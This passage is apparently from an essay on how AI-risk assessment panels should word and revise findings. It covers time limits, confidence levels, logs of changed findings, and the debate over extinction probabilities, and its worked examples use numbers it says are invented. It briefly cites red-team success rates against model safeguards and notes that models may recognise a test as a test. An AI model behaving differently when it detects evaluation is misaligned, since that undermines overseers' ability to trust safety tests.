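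| Give a time limit | An undated warning or reassurance can never fail | A danger just beyond the limit looks smaller than it is |
| Keep likelihood apart from confidence | Weak evidence of a danger doesn't make the danger small | The panel has to explain two judgements |
| Print the range of members' estimates | An average hides a worried or sceptical minority | Campaigners can quote only the highest or lowest figure |
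| Keep a public log of changed findings | Readers can tell new evidence from new wording | Staff time, and every retreat is public |
| Grade earlier findings in each new edition | The panel learns which judgements it tends to get wrong | Members may prefer safe claims |

Besides giving a cut-off date at the front of the report, a panel should put the name and release date of the tested model beside each finding, because a study published last month may have tested a model released two years ago.

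The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) took a step towards a log of changes to its findings by including a page of notable developments since the previous edition. The page covers changes in AI, in the evidence and in company practice, but does not set old findings beside new ones. A log entry would give the old and new wording of a finding, the date of the change, and whether the reason was new evidence, a different scope or clearer wording.

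People other than the original writers should grade the findings. They could give each sentence one of the four verdicts in the table of 11 old findings (held, failed, still open, impossible to judge) and score numerical forecasts separately. They could also compare the scores with those of a simple rule such as "nothing will change". A panel that predicts only the obvious will not beat that rule, so the comparison would discourage safe predictions.

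### The UN panel's warning, rewritten

The UN panel warned that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This version adds the parts missing from that warning. All its numbers, including the test result, are invented.

> We estimate a 4 per cent chance that general-purpose AI will cause a catastrophe before 2032. By a catastrophe we mean an event outside military use that kills at least 10,000 people within a year and that, according to an independent inquiry, would not have happened without the AI. We are concerned because safeguards lag behind capabilities. In April 2026 outside testers got past the safeguards of the newest models in 12 per cent of attempts. We will treat the gap as closed if that figure falls below 1 per cent. We see a 60 per cent chance that the gap will still be open at the end of 2028. We put the chance of a catastrophe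 at 6 per cent if it is open then and 1 per cent if it is closed. We have low confidence in these estimates because few studies link test results to real harm. Of our 40 members, 36 gave estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, which ranged from below 0.1 to 30 per cent, with half of them between 1 and 6 per cent. The other four thought that the evidence did not justify a number.

The 4 per cent follows from the other figures, since 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. The threshold of 10,000 deaths is arbitrary and could have been 1,000 or a million. The panel should set it before anyone makes an estimate, because members who already have a number in mind may pick the definition that suits it. The inquiry would settle most disputes about the cause, though perhaps not for years.

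The rewritten finding is more than ten times as long as the original, and most people will only ever see a sentence of it. When Le Poidevin reported the panel's findings for Reuters on the day of publication, the warning took up one clause, that there were "no guarantees" AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel should therefore write the short version itself:

> We estimate, with low confidence, a 4 per cent chance that general-purpose AI will cause a non-military event that kills at least 10,000 people before 2032.

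### Revising the estimate after one new test

Suppose the testers repeat their exercise in April 2027 and get past the newest models' safeguards in only 3 of every 100 attempts. The members now see a 30 per cent chance that the gap will still be open at the end of 2028.

The panel must also account for the time that has passed. In July 2026 there were 66 months left before 2032, and in May 2027 there are 56. If no catastrophe has happened and the risk is the same every month, the 6 and 1 per cent figures should both shrink by about 15 per cent, whatever the test result.

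| Part of the finding | July 2026 | May 2027 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time limit | 10,000 deaths, before 2032 | The same | |
| Attempts that got past safeguards | 12 in 100 | 3 in 100 | New test |
| Chance that the gap is open at the end of 2028 | 60% | 30% | New test |
| Chance of a catastrophe if it is open | 6% | 5.1% | Less time left |
| Chance of a catastrophe if it is closed | 1% | 0.85% | Less time left |
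| Overall chance | 4% | 2.1% | Both |
| Confidence | Low | Low | |

The shorter period alone would lower the estimate from 4 to 3.4 per cent, and the new test lowers it to 2.1. The panel would print "about 2 per cent" and keep the decimals in the log so that others could repeat the calculation. Confidence stays low because the result comes from one test, which the models may have recognised as a test.

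The panel would handle bad news the same way. If the testers had succeeded in 20 of every 100 attempts and the members had raised their figure from 60 to 90 per cent, the overall estimate would have risen to about 4.7 per cent. In either case the panel should keep the 2032 deadline, because moving it would make the old and new figures hard to compare. If the panel also wants to look further ahead, it can add a second estimate with a later deadline.

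### Proposals for AI assessments

Most published proposals for AI assessments are mainly about who should write them and how often. Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favoured two tracks, one led by the UN and one run independently by scientists. The UN panel and the international report now roughly match that arrangement.

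Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) paid more attention to content in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They suggested that a working group on risk aim for an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for evaluating it. Working groups would publish reports and update them six months later. Experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report and include "all credible positions", partly to show how uncertain an issue was. But someone has to decide which positions are credible, and a majority could exclude an awkward one, a problem the report can avoid by printing every member's estimate.

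Velasco and colleagues drew on the experience of older UN scientific bodies to argue that AI needs faster reporting cycles than traditional panels have developed, and that assessment should stay separate from regulation. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has evaluated the evidence since 1955 and left safety standards to others. It has kept its authority but can be slow to respond to new issues. Separation should also make revision easier, because a panel that sets no rules can lower an estimate without having to repeal a rule.

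In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, written before the UN panel existed, Bommasani (2025) argued that no organisation was forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and that the international report mainly brought evidence together. He wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, to take on the task and learn from the IPCC. He described the IPCC as using its likelihood terms to reflect disagreement when authors cannot reach consensus. Copying that practice would be risky, and it conflicts with the IPCC's own guidance on findings with limited evidence and low agreement.

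*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to express confidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. It recommends a diagram with at least four parts: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. In its sample wording, the assessor also confirms that they have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. An international panel could use the same format for a finding about risk.

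*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving probabilities together with a judgement of the "strength of knowledge" behind them. The probability can be an interval. For example, an assessor might put an AI system's chance of producing inaccurate information at 25 to 50 per cent, which is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip. A judgement that the knowledge is weak would not mean that the assessor had done poor work.

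According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), authors widely adopted the IPCC's five-step confidence scale but left most statements of "very low confidence" out of their final reports. If an AI panel did the same, it would omit many of its findings on the least understood dangers. O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, adds that the scale's stylised language makes the reports harder to read.

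### The case against numbers

Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 international report, and Sayash Kapoor belonged to its writing group. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. If it bans the release of open models because of an estimated 10 per cent chance of extinction, the companies and researchers harmed by the ban can fairly ask how that estimate was made.

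Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or their own judgement. Insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no close precedent. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought neither could show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

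Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they use physics to estimate how often larger ones happen and how much harm they do. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government policy.

That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

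A good record on other questions is little help in choosing between these people. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the other forecaster would have the better Brier score.

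They also saw reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many answers does not remove a bias that most forecasters share.

Percentages also seem more solid than words, even when they come from guesses. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. With billions of lives at stake, even a guess of 1 per cent can seem to justify stopping AI development. Politicians can quote whichever end of the range of estimates suits them.

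### How far the replies succeed

The trillion is so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, as in a tournament, a similar calculation gives about 80,000, or roughly 800 if every question concerns an event with less than a 1 per cent chance. But nobody has 800 settled questions about rare AI disasters, and a forecaster who is good at predicting rare earthquakes may not be good at predicting AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore the more serious objection.

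Another reply is that a government still has to judge the risk even if it refuses to put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be sure of that either. The comment is a fair objection to confident opposition to restrictions, but it gives no more reason to trust any expert's estimate of 5 per cent.

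A report can avoid false precision by giving a range, though a wide range can give a minister little guidance. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are so uncertain and preferred to show the whole spread of possible values. Showing the spread is more candid than giving a single figure, but the spread is still a guess if the inputs are guesses.

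Conditional estimates are more useful, because the risk depends on what people do about it. The rewritten finding gives separate estimates for an open gap and a closed one, and this also shows which numbers have evidence behind them. A panel could base the 60 per cent on several years of test results, but the 6 and 1 per cent would still be mostly judgement.

The best-supported reply is to give numbers only for claims that people can check within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree for AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record, but they warn that forecasters often make a question easy to settle by making it less important. In 2024 the Metaculus community gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

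Counts of real incidents would matter more to governments than exam results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases. A panel could forecast how many incidents of a defined kind one of these sources will record in 2028. A rise in reports might only reflect better reporting, so the panel should choose incidents that are hard to miss, such as a hospital closing for a day.

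These replies justify giving numbers for near-term, measurable claims, but not basing policy on the average answer to a survey about extinction. A forecast of a non-military event that kills 10,000 people falls in between, because past epidemics and industrial accidents provide imperfect reference classes. A panel could reasonably print an estimate for such an event if it labels the figure as judgement and gives its members' reasons.

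### What a panel can publish if it accepts the objection

A panel that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in full could keep its definition of a catastrophe and publish this, again with invented numbers:

> We do not estimate the chance that general-purpose AI will cause a catastrophe before 2032, because the evidence is limited and agreement among us is low. We are concerned because outside testers got past the safeguards of the newest models in 12 of every 100 attempts in April 2026. We think there is a 60 per cent chance that this success rate will still be at least 1 in 100 at the end of 2028. If it falls below that, we will withdraw this warning or give a new reason for it.

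Six of the eight practices stay the same: the definition, the date of the evidence, the premise, the time limit, the log and the grading. The panel can still separate likelihood from confidence by rating the evidence and the agreement and leaving out the likelihood. It can also print the range of members' estimates behind the 60 per cent, which anyone could score in early 2029.

Members would have to explain their disagreement about the catastrophe itself in words, and could say whether more evidence would settle it. In the Delphi study of 272 specialists, Saeri found that disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks was largely factual, while disagreement about who should be responsible for them was largely about values, so better data would narrow only the factual disagreement.

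Governments could use the finding that gives no probability of catastrophe to support measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy, and incident reporting may be an example. The finding would be much less useful to a government deciding whether to halt the training of new models, because that decision depends much more on the probability.
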